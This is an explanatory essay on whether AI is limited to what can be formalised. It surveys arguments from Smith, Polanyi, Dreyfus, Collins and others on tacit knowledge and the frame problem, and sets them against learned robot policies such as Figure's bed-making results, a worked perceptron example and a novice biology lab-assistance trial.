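# Is AI limited to what can be formalised? The messiness of the physical world as a boundary on AI capability

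## The claim, and what formalising and abstracting mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs work on descriptions, which are strings of symbols or arrays of numbers that stand for something else. Since the 1960s, some philosophers, economists and roboticists have argued that this limits what AI can do. They argue that a program succeeds where people can reduce a situation to a formal description, as they can with chess, but that people can never fully reduce the physical world to one. If they are right, machines can play board games but cannot do nursing or housework.

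Robots that learn from data challenge the argument. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure reported that its humanoid robot had completed 56% of its attempts at household chores, including making beds, in 30 homes it had never entered before. These results are the company's own, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes, and have not been independently peer reviewed. Whether such a result refutes the argument depends on what "cannot be formalised" means, and people use the phrase in at least five different ways.

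### The argument in its strongest form

*The Limits of Correctness* (1985), by Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist then at Xerox, is probably the clearest statement of the claim. Smith was writing about program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program is correct, and about the hope that such proofs could make automated missile defence safe. He opens with an incident on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar. The people assessing the threat held off, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have helped, because it only compares a program with its designers' model of the world, and these designers had not thought of the moon.

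Smith argues that a computer works on representations, which its designers frame in terms of some model, a delimited way of conceiving the subject. Every model must omit most of its subject, because a system that kept every detail would be overwhelmed and never act. Action, however, takes place in the whole world, as when a farmer who grasps a plough digs up the real field. Whatever the model omitted is therefore still there when the machine acts, and it can decide the outcome. Smith's everyday example is a traffic light triggered by a metal detector under the road, which leaves cyclists waiting because bicycles contain too little iron to set it off.

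As Smith himself says, all four steps also apply to people, because human thinking is just as partial. The argument therefore cannot show on its own that machines must fall short of people. It does establish a limit on guarantees. The software engineer Michael Jackson, whom egdaylight quotes, says that where a computer controls the material world, formal reasoning "can demonstrate the presence of error, but never its absence".

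To argue from "no guarantee" to "no competence", one must also assume that people can cope with what their models omit and machines cannot. Smith's account of how people cope centres on feedback. People find out how good their model was by acting on it, provided they have adequate senses, some capacity to revise, and enough leeway to survive small mistakes. He allows that an industrial robot already had a little of this feedback in 1985, since it could use video or force sensors to check whether its claw had closed on the part. We can find out how much of it machines can have by building them.

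### Abstraction and formalisation

Abstraction means keeping some features of a situation and dropping the rest. A road map, for example, keeps junctions and distances but leaves out a fallen tree, even though the tree blocks cars. Formalisation means describing a situation in fixed symbols and rules, or in numbers, completely enough that a procedure can act on the description alone.

The rules of chess also leave out details such as the weight of the pieces and the weather outside, but these omissions don't affect the game because no legal move depends on them. In an example from the Open University's *Formal systems*, a knight could be shaped like a piece of broccoli and the game would be the same.

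In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) describes a formal system as a game defined by its tokens, its starting position and the moves allowed in each position. The game is self-contained, so nothing outside it makes a difference to it. Haugeland contrasts this with politics and courtship, where almost anything could turn out to be relevant. The game is also definite, meaning it has no borderline cases, as when a peg in a board game is either in a hole or not. Finally, a player can tell whether any move is legal by checking a finite number of things.

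He also offers a good test of whether a task is formal, which is to see if it stays the same when different objects are used. Peg solitaire, in which pegs jump over one another into empty holes, can be turned into a game of moving 33 labelled dominoes between two baskets. The two look nothing alike, but every position and move in one has a counterpart in the other, so they are formally the same game. Nobody can do the same with making a bed, because replacing the duvet with a stiff board changes the task.

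Whether a formal description is complete enough depends on its purpose. A thermostat needs only the temperature, so for its purpose that one number formalises the room. Every formal description of a physical thing is also an abstraction that leaves something out, so pointing to an omission proves very little. The dispute is over whether any description of a messy situation can be complete enough for the task.

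### Five things "cannot be formalised" can mean

Take a robot that walks into a bedroom it has never seen and has to make the bed.

Bed-making may be impossible to write down as rules. A person who makes beds well cannot say how hard to pull the sheet or exactly when to let go. Michael Polanyi and Hubert Dreyfus based their philosophical arguments on such tacit knowledge, which a person can use without being able to state it fully.

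A separate difficulty is that nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. There may be a cat under the duvet or a glass of water balanced on the mattress, or the far side of the bed may be against a wall. Working out which of indefinitely many facts matter to an action, without checking them all, is known as the frame problem.

The way a duvet falls is also hard to predict, because it depends on the duvet's creases, its filling and what it catches on. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the company's account of two robots making a bed together in May 2026, describes bedding as having no fixed pose, no rigid geometry and no standard place to grip. In the same account, the robots correct wrinkles as the fabric settles after each pull, which suggests that a machine can manage with a poor forecast if it looks again after each pull.

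Alternatively, data may not capture the experience. A camera worn by someone making a bed records where their hands went, but not the drag of the cloth on their fingers. This objection differs from the one about rules, because many skills that nobody can state as rules still show up clearly on video.

Last, nobody may be able to say precisely what counts as success. Figure had to define success to score its September tests. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the pillows and both duvet corners had to reach the top third of the bed with the cloth smooth, within a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. A partly made bed scored nothing. This definition is usable, but a duvet pulled smooth over somebody's lost glasses would also meet it.

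A task can easily be formalised in one of these five senses but not in another. Chess has complete rules and an exact definition of winning, but no one can predict who will win. A company could write down what counts as a well-made bed without writing down the skill of making one. An argument that moves from one sense to a conclusion about another therefore needs a further step to connect them.

### A programmed robot and a learned policy

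An engineer who programs a robot to make a bed decides beforehand what it will do. The program locates the corners of the mattress, moves the gripper to a set point on the duvet, closes the gripper, and drags the duvet along a set path. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) describes the traditional design as separate controllers for walking and for handling things, joined by a state machine, which is a chart of stages with rules for moving from each to the next. The robot walks, stops, stabilises, reaches, grasps, and walks again. If an object shifts between stages and the engineer wrote no branch for that, the sequence fails. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the large majority of deployed industrial robots still follow scripted routines or work under teleoperation, meaning a person controls them remotely.

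A policy is a function that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. In a learning robot it is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. If o stands for the sensor readings, a for the motor command and θ for the adjustable numbers, then a = π_θ(o). In the simplest kind of training, engineers collect many pairs (oᵢ, aᵢ) from someone guiding the robot through the job, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts θ to reduce the total error, which is the sum of ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖² over all the pairs. A policy trained this way to handle a duvet contains no explicit reference to duvets, and what the robot does at a rumpled corner depends on what people did at corners that looked similar.

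Engineers often train a model broadly first, which is called pretraining, and then adapt it to a particular task. Figure pretrained its newest model on recordings of human behaviour, then trained it on each chore in places other than the 30 test homes. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, says that mixing many kinds of data teaches its policy which objects belong where and the order of steps in making a bed, as well as the movements themselves.

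Figure's January system shows that learning can replace much hand-written description but still relies on some formal description. Figure says that one network takes in images from the head and palm cameras, fingertip pressure and joint positions, and sets targets for every joint 200 times a second. Below it, a smaller network handles balance, replacing 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. But Figure trained the balance network entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel virtual environments, and a simulator is itself a formal description of bodies, weights and contacts. The engineers no longer had to describe how to keep one's balance, but they still needed a description of the relevant physics, a choice of sensors and a target for training.

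### A formal machine and a formal description of the task

Every digital computer is a formal system. Haugeland calls it an "automatic formal system", a device that moves its own tokens according to the rules. This is as true of a computer running a robot's learned policy as of one playing chess, since the robot's cameras deliver arrays of numbers and the processor does arithmetic on them by fixed rules. It does not follow that anyone must have a formal description of bed-making.

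Alan Turing (1950) responded to an early version of this argument, which held that people cannot be machines because nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality. He agreed that nobody can write such rules. If a fault makes a traffic light show red and green together, for example, a driver might decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may cause some further difficulty later. Turing rejected the conclusion because it confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can consciously follow, such as "stop at a red light", while laws of behaviour are the laws of nature as they apply to a human body. A lack of complete rules of conduct is no evidence that there are no laws of behaviour. He then described machines that learn. Their basic operating rules never change, yet their teacher may have very little idea of what is going on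 inside them.

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, thought Turing's distinction proved less than it seemed to. Physical laws may well cover every movement of a human body, and a computer could in principle solve the equations. But that would simulate the body's chemistry, whereas AI researchers wanted a program that processes data about the world by logical rules. Nothing in physics shows that such rules exist for everyday behaviour.

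This is a strong reply to the AI of 1972, but a learned policy does not fit easily into his scheme. Although it processes data from the world rather than solving equations about a body, it applies rules of arithmetic, and no one has to find the rules of bed-making first.

People still confuse the two questions. Erik Larson, who writes on the limits of AI, argues in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence, Science and the Limits of Knowledge* (2025) that AI works by narrowing a problem and confining it to a representation and a specification. That accurately describes what the designers of a chess program did. For language models, he says the representation is tokens, the fragments of text such models work on, and the specification is the loop that predicts the next token. He concludes that the machinery is fixed however wide the subject matter. This is true, but it is true of every computer,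 and it leaves open how wide a range of situations the machinery can handle.

### Limits in principle and practical limits

No amount of data, computing power or engineering could remove a limit in principle, whereas a practical limit comes from present data, hardware, methods or cost. The same series of failures can be interpreted as a sign of either. In his preface to Dreyfus's book, the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger observed that Dreyfus took slow progress in AI as a sign of impenetrable barriers, while others considered it normal when solving hard technical problems. Oettinger wrote that new evidence, from AI itself or from fields such as psychology and neurophysiology, might some day confirm or refute either position.

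One clear success refutes a claim that something is impossible, but no number of failures can prove it. Some such claims are specific enough to test. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert made fun of Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Any robot that can keep up a rally refutes that argument.

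Establishing a limit in principle requires an argument from logic or physics. Dreyfus cites one from H. J. Bremermann, who calculated that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. If the figure is right, it rules out some calculations even for a computer the size of the Earth, but it does not rule out making the bed by a method that needs less calculation.

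The useful evidence about a practical limit comes from experiments that change one resource and leave the rest alone. Figure compared two versions of its robot that had the same training on the chores, only one of which had also been pretrained. The success rate was 9% without pretraining and 56% with it, so a shortage of the right data was at least part of what had been stopping the robot. The result pools three chores and gives no separate rate for beds, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports Figure's own caution that general humanoid robotics is not solved. The 44% of attempts that failed are equally compatible with a barrier somewhere ahead and with too little data, and only further experiments of the same kind could distinguish these explanations.

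## Knowledge that cannot be written down as rules

According to the argument from tacit knowledge, skilled action rests on knowledge that nobody can state, and a computer can do only what somebody has stated as instructions. If both premises are true, a computer can never have such skill. The argument would apply even to a bedroom with no surprises, because it concerns only the knowledge of how to make the bed.

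### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, starts *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his favourite examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright again. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland recounts that Polanyi worked out the rule for this curve: for a given angle of lean, its curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, or 1/r = g tan θ / v², where r is the radius of the curve, θ the lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At a lean of 5°, the radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 7 metres at half that speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help them stay upright.

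In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) distinguishes what we attend to from what we rely on while attending to something else, to explain why skilled people struggle to describe their skills. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on his awareness of the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. Concentrating on the separate movements of any skill spoils the performance in the same way. Skills are therefore hard for the people who have them to describe, because describing them takes attention that the performance needs elsewhere.

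Polanyi thought recognition works like this too. Most descriptions of a face fit millions of people, yet we can pick out a friend at a glance. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and even then the likeness was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about. Polanyi also cites experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect a shock at those syllables but misidentified them when asked. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) extends the claim to science, arguing that no rules can account for how someone finds a good idea for an inquiry.

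All this shows that people often cannot state the skills they have. It doesn't show that nobody ever could, and Polanyi didn't claim so. He allowed that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that somebody may work out how we balance on a bicycle, as he partly had himself. His point was that we can cycle without knowing this. He did doubt that such findings could ever be complete, because a pupil who has learned the parts of a skill from a teacher must still discover the knack of coordinating them.

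### Dreyfus on rules and expertise

Dreyfus traces the opposite view, that real knowledge can always be stated, to Plato. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks Euthyphro what makes all pious actions pious, so that he can judge any action by the answer. Plato went on to demand explicit definitions of all knowledge, which meant that a cook who worked by taste had no knowledge. Leibniz admitted in the seventeenth century that the most important skills of the trades were still unwritten, but he thought practice was just a more complicated theory that somebody could write up. Dreyfus saw the digital computer as a continuation of this project. He granted that a computer can in principle reproduce any process that people can formalise as instructions for handling discrete elements, but he denied that everyday skill is such a process.

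In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer and applied mathematician, later described five stages of skill, from novice through advanced beginner, competence and proficiency to expertise. A novice follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a speed the driving instructor has given. An expert driver knows when to change by sound and feel, without consulting a rule. According to Fjelland's summary of the brothers' view, experts who try to explain what they do usually return to a lower level and give the sort of rule a beginner would use.

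This was a serious objection to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs whose makers interviewed specialists and encoded the answers as rules. If the brothers were right, even very good doctors could give the engineers only the rules a beginner would follow. But the objection applies only to programs built from experts' answers, so it would take a separate argument to show that programs that get their knowledge in other ways are limited too.

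### Polanyi's paradox and Moravec's paradox

The labour economist David Autor coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating what people know only tacitly. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022), he treats a job as a bundle of tasks and calls a task routine if it follows explicit, fully specified rules. Programmers usually had to specify every step, branch and exception in advance, so computers took over routine tasks such as calculation and proofreading, but not the work of managers and researchers, or of waiters and cleaners. A hotel cleaner, for example, has to judge that a drink can on the floor is probably rubbish, while a perfume bottle there has probably fallen.

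This helps to explain why, in the United States and Europe, the share of jobs in well-paid and badly paid occupations grew while the share in middle-paid ones, such as clerical and production work, shrank. That pattern is good evidence that conventional software needed stated rules, but it is weak evidence about software that acquires its behaviour differently. Autor himself says that AI has removed the need for stated rules, though in 2022 he still expected low-paid service work to automate slowly.

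In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's abilities in perception and movement. This contrast between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines is now called Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The older abilities are highly refined and run without conscious effort, so walking across a room feels easy. Reasoning feels hard because people are not very good at it, which also makes it easier for a machine to match them. If he is right, we should expect to be unable to state how we walk, since the ability is far older than speech.

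But how long ago an ability evolved is a poor guide to whether machines can acquire it, because engineers use methods other than natural selection. Programmers struggled for decades with language, which Moravec considers a recent ability, until they trained networks on enormous quantities of text. Networks became good at recognising objects in photographs in the 2010s, even though vision is ancient, once researchers had assembled large collections of labelled pictures. In both cases the supply of examples seems to have mattered more than the evolutionary history.

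### How a network learns a distinction that nobody has stated

A small example shows how a computer can work without stated rules. Suppose a grocer can tell ripe peaches from unripe ones but cannot say how. An engineer measures the softness and redness of four peaches on scales from 0 to 3 and asks the grocer whether each one is ripe.

| Peach | Softness | Redness | Grocer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
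| A | 3 | 1 | ripe |
| B | 1 | 3 | ripe |
| C | 2 | 0 | unripe |
| D | 0 | 2 | unripe |

Neither firmness nor redness alone is enough to judge ripeness. B is ripe although it is firmer than C, and A is ripe although it is less red than D.

The smallest possible network is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each measurement by an adjustable number called a weight, adds a constant, and answers "ripe" if the total is above zero:

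w₁ × softness + w₂ × redness + b > 0

Both weights and the constant b start at zero. The program goes through the peaches in order, using a correction procedure that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in the 1950s. If the neuron's answer matches the grocer's, the program changes nothing. If the neuron rejected a ripe peach, the program adds the peach's two measurements to the two weights and adds 1 to the constant. If the neuron accepted an unripe peach, the program subtracts these amounts instead.

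Peach A scores 0 at the start, so the neuron calls it unripe. The grocer called it ripe, so the weights become 3 and 1 and the constant becomes 1. B now scores 7, which is correct, but so does C, which is wrong. The full list of corrections is short:

| Pass through the peaches | Peach the neuron got wrong | Its score | New w₁, w₂ and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 1 | C | 7 | 1, 1, 0 |
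| 1 | D | 2 | 1, −1, −1 |
| 2 | B | −3 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 2 | C | 4 | 0, 2, −1 |
| 2 | D | 3 | 0, 0, −2 |
| 3 | A | −2 | 3, 1, −1 |
| 3 | C | 5 | 1, 1, −2 |

After the eighth correction, the neuron classifies all four peaches correctly. It now outputs "ripe" whenever softness and redness add up to more than 2, and it can classify peaches the grocer has never touched. For example, it classifies a peach that scores 2 on both measures as ripe.

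Nobody stated that rule. The grocer only gave verdicts, and the engineer chose the measurements and wrote the correction procedure, which contains nothing about ripeness. A computer needs stated instructions, but they can be instructions for learning, so the premise that somebody must first state the skill is false.

Large networks do the same, but at a scale where nobody can read off the result. Fjelland describes a network that recognises objects in pictures. An early layer of neurons may respond to light and dark, the next to edges, a later one to more complex shapes, and the last to the combinations that mark a particular object. Training sets the weights in every layer, so no engineer has to decide that edges matter. Autor uses the example of chairs. A written definition that requires four legs and a back excludes stools, and a looser one includes tables, but a network can learn to identify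 chairs from labelled pictures. Autor writes that "computers now know more than they can tell us", because the network's rules remain tacit.

A program can also become better than the people it learns from. Expert players of the board game Go often judged a position by intuition and could say only that it had "good shape". DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo on games between competent players, then improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Engineers can train robots from demonstrations in much the same way as the peach neuron, except that the robot learns to produce motor commands instead of verdicts.

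The same examples can fit more than one rule. A rule that accepted only totals above 3 would fit the grocer's four verdicts on the peaches just as well. The two rules give different results for a peach with softness 1 and redness 2, and the data don't settle which result the grocer would agree with.

### What is left of Dreyfus's case

Dreyfus made this gap his main objection to neural networks. He and his brother discussed networks in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), and he returned to them in 1992 in a new introduction to his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He thought networks supported his account of skill, since they could behave sensibly in a domain without anyone having a theory of it. But he doubted that they would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits indefinitely many rules, and a network may settle on one that no person would consider.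 He thought a network might need something like the brain's size and structure to share our sense of which cases are alike. To learn from its own experience as we do, it might also require human needs and emotions and a human-like body.

Dreyfus's example was a network that an army had supposedly trained to spot tanks among trees, but that had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Nobody seems to have traced the original experiment. A better documented case is a program that separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, who ran the experiment in 2016, deliberately chose training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, to see whether people would spot the flaw. Fjelland retells the case as if the flaw had been discovered in a system that had seemed accurate. The experiment shows that the failure Dreyfus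 described can happen, but not how often it does.

The objection about generalisation still holds, but it doesn't show that a network cannot learn the right rule. More varied examples exclude more of the wrong rules. Some pictures of wolves on grass would have ruled out the snow rule, and the grocer's verdict on one more peach would decide between the two ripeness rules. Engineers can also test how well a network has generalised by trying it on cases that were not in its training data. No finite set of examples guarantees that the network will learn the right rule, but the same limit applies to the grocer's apprentice.

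Dreyfus's point about the body is harder to settle. According to Oettinger's preface, Dreyfus accepted in 1972 that people could in principle build an artificial agent with a body if they used components sufficiently like those of a human being, but he doubted that they could do it with a digital computer. Fjelland revives the argument in a stronger form, accepting that AlphaGo handles a kind of tacit knowledge but saying that this knowledge belongs to an idealised world. He says computers cannot have human-like intelligence because they do not grow up, belong to a culture or act in the world. This describes AlphaGo fairly, but a robot that pulls a sheet, looks at the wrinkles and pulls again is acting in the world, even though a digital computer controls it, so only the part of Fjelland's argument about growing up in a culture remains.

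### Whether written advice can pass on a hands-on skill

Polanyi's remark about the gap in any instruction also applies to chatbots. A language model may answer exam questions about laboratory methods better than most biologists and still be unable to make a beginner competent at laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

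The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols and no training except in safety and in using language models. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

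Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, but with only nine successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

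They then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimates that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the help might have reduced successes by a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half. The model gives an 85.5% probability that there was some benefit. But the researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is better treated as a lead for further work than as a finding.

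The trial tested whether advice that comes mostly as text can convey hands-on skill to people. It doesn't directly show whether robots can learn such skills, since a robot that learns from demonstrations doesn't need anyone to put the skill into words. Its evidence about tacit knowledge in people is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which would fit with people learning manual technique by watching. But many beginners managed cell culture, 55.3% with the internet alone and 68.8% with AI help. The researchers had expected it to be hard for them, because students usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by eye from a mentor. People did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Those are mistakes in knowledge that can be written down, and a more accurate model would make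 fewer of them.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Part of the difficulty is that researchers in AI, psychology and other fields use the phrase "tacit knowledge" in significantly different ways, as Gourlay (2002) found in *Tacit knowledge, tacit knowing or behaving?*. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to why it goes unstated.

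Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could state but hasn't, perhaps because it is secret or because nobody realises that anyone needs to hear it. In the 1970s Collins studied physicists who were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded using published papers alone; they needed contact with people who had already built one. The length of one electrical lead mattered, and some people who had built working lasers did not know this. Learning from examples can capture this kind of knowledge, but only if the data include the relevant detail. A network trained on measurements of working and failed lasers, including the length of the lead, could learn that the length matters even if nobody had said so.

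Somatic tacit knowledge goes unstated because of how human bodies and brains work. Collins, like Polanyi, uses the example of balancing on a bicycle, but he draws a different lesson from it. If gravity were so weak that a bicycle took minutes to fall over, he suggests, a rider could keep it up by following written rules. People are normally too slow to use such rules, but a computer is fast enough. Somatic knowledge therefore sets no limit in principle on machines, and Figure's learned balance controller is an example of a machine acquiring this kind of skill. The remaining difficulties are practical, such as recording what a hand feels.

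Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by living in that society. Staying upright on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding in traffic also takes a sense of what other road users expect, which differs from country to country. Collins argued that nobody knew how to build a machine that could acquire collective tacit knowledge, because the machine would have to take part in social life as people do.

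Learning from examples has captured more of this knowledge than his argument suggests. The idiom of a language is thoroughly collective, and language models write idiomatic English although nobody has listed its rules. A network trained on enough records of what hotel cleaners throw away and what they put back on the shelf would probably learn to treat the drink can and the perfume bottle differently. A network with fixed weights will fall behind as conventions change, but engineers can retrain it or give it newer information.

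Cases without a precedent are more difficult. Suppose a guest has left a half-finished jigsaw puzzle on the bed that a robot has to make. No convention covers this, and the right action depends on what the people in that house would mind. The robot does not need to belong to the household to predict what they would mind, or to ask them, but it does need to recognise that the jigsaw matters in a way that a crumpled newspaper probably would not.

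## Knowing what matters in an open-ended situation

A robot with every manual skill could still ruin the jigsaw on the bed if it failed to notice that the jigsaw matters. The problem of picking out what matters without checking everything is called the frame problem, a name that originally referred to a much narrower puzzle in logic.

### From a puzzle in logic to a puzzle about relevance

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in mathematical logic so that a program could deduce their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains their difficulty with two rules: an object has a new colour after someone paints it, and a new position after someone moves it. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. A program can deduce from the rules that the object is in the garden, but not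 that it is still blue, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

The obvious fix is to add rules, called frame axioms, that state what each action does not change. Painting and moving need only two. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties need almost M × N frame axioms, or nearly 50,000 for 100 actions and 500 properties. Researchers wanted instead a single default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because new facts never cancel old conclusions in it. A program that assumes an object keeps its colour when moved must be able to withdraw that conclusion if it learns that the object was moved into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow this, and these have more or less solved the narrow problem.

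The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw a deeper difficulty, which he illustrated in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had this information but had not worked out that the bomb would come along, and the explosion destroys the robot. Its designers build another robot that deduces the consequences of an action before acting. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that removing the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They then build one that ignores irrelevant consequences, and the bomb goes off while it is still working through the thousands of consequences it has decided to ignore.

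Many AI programs avoided this work by updating only the facts an action directly concerned. If a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, it records the cup's new position and leaves the rest of its database alone. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the database now has the spoon in the wrong place. Designers also can't fix in advance which facts go with which action, because that depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to register that the cup is ready to fill, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to register that the shelf is bare. Dreyfus thought this led to a regress. The robot would have to recognise its context from the relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on a wider context.

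The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that anything could turn out to be relevant to anything else, and he considered this a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, is more sceptical, and describes the objections that philosophers call the frame problem as only superficially related to each other. These objections mostly concern robots that store their knowledge as sentences. Extending them to learned policies would need a separate argument, because learned policies do not store knowledge this way.

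### The large-world argument

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger makes an argument meant to cover every computer, using the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. A small world, such as draughts, has all its relevant possibilities listed in advance, while a large world, such as a bedroom, does not. Jaeger argues that living things inhabit a large world and algorithms a small one, made up of their code, their data and the computer they run on. In his view, a robot body doesn't change this, because the program still receives only what its sensors encode.

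Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, had already based an impossibility argument on similar ideas. It has three premises:

- A real situation has no complete list of the features that might matter in it, or of the uses its objects might have.
- An algorithm can work only inside a frame, a set of categories and aims, that somebody else has fixed for it.
- Nothing is relevant except to a being with needs of its own.

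They conclude that living things can discover new uses for what is around them and that algorithms cannot. Since general intelligence requires this kind of improvisation, they also conclude that no computer of the present kind can have it.

### The uses of a screwdriver

An affordance is a use that an object has for a particular agent. One affordance of a screwdriver is turning screws, but Roli and colleagues point out that people can also use it to open a tin of paint, wedge a door, scrape putty off a window or stab someone. The list has no natural end, because the uses depend on what the user wants and can do, and on what else is at hand.

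Nobody can deduce one use of an object from another, either. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so someone could know all about the block as a paperweight without considering its corners.

*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) concludes from this that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver or, in general, search for a new one, because the uses are indefinite in number and, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. Kauffman (2014), in *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution*, even calls the number infinite. The 2022 paper is more careful and claims only that nobody can know all the uses in advance.

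That is plausible, but the conclusion about algorithms does not follow. Things can be listed even if they have no natural order. A program could print every possible string of up to 500 letters and spaces in alphabetical order, and the output would include every use of a screwdriver that anyone could describe in that length. The output would be useless, because nearly all of it would be nonsense and the program would have no test for which strings described real uses. A robot trying to open a tin does have a test, since it can try the screwdriver on the lid and detect whether the tin opens.

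The lack of a complete list also doesn't mean that an algorithm can't find new items. Kurt Gödel's work in logic implies that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods, yet programs can still prove new theorems. Roli and colleagues make this comparison themselves and grant that number theory still works for most problems. Similarly, a robot might find the use it needs for a screwdriver even if it could never list every use.

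Programs can write long lists of uses for objects. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.2 describe the parts of 3,816 household objects and what each part could do, including improvised uses. The model produced 157,427 entries, about 41 per object. However, a use that sounds plausible may still fail when someone tries it.

Roli and colleagues give an example of a task they think a robot could not do. The robot has to open a coconut, and its only tool is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. By moving about at random, it might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it would have no reason to consider this more useful than the discovery that the block can move to the left. If the solution takes several steps, the robot cannot tell whether it is getting closer, so success would be "blind luck over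 some unknown time scale".

This fairly describes a robot with no experience. A robot that had learned from thousands of recordings of hard things breaking brittle ones would have a reason to try the corner first, and one robot has used a banana to sweep a block. Roli and colleagues would answer that a use is not a new affordance if the program can work it out from what it already contains. But people who crack a coconut on an engine block also have years of experience of hitting things, so if relevant experience disqualifies the robot, it should disqualify them too.

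### Whether fixed sensors and weights fix the concepts

A program's inputs limit what it can learn. The single neuron that learned to sort peaches received only their softness and redness, so no amount of training would have let it use their smell. Roli and colleagues think every program has this kind of limit, and compare programs to a box of Lego. The bricks can be combined in a huge number of ways, but only those that the studs allow. With sticky tape and a cutter, people can make pieces and joints that nobody defined beforehand.

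The comparison suits a program whose inputs are types of brick but not one whose inputs are pixels, because a camera records a cut brick as easily as a whole one. Even a 100-by-100 image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with just over 3,000 digits. Nobody has sorted these into kinds of object in advance. A network forms its categories in training, and they don't have to match any list its designers had in mind.

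They also illustrate the difference with a puzzle that can be solved simply by counting the closed loops in the shapes of the digits. A program that receives an 8 as a number cannot find this solution because the number has no loops, whereas a picture of the 8 includes them, even if the program never learns to count them.

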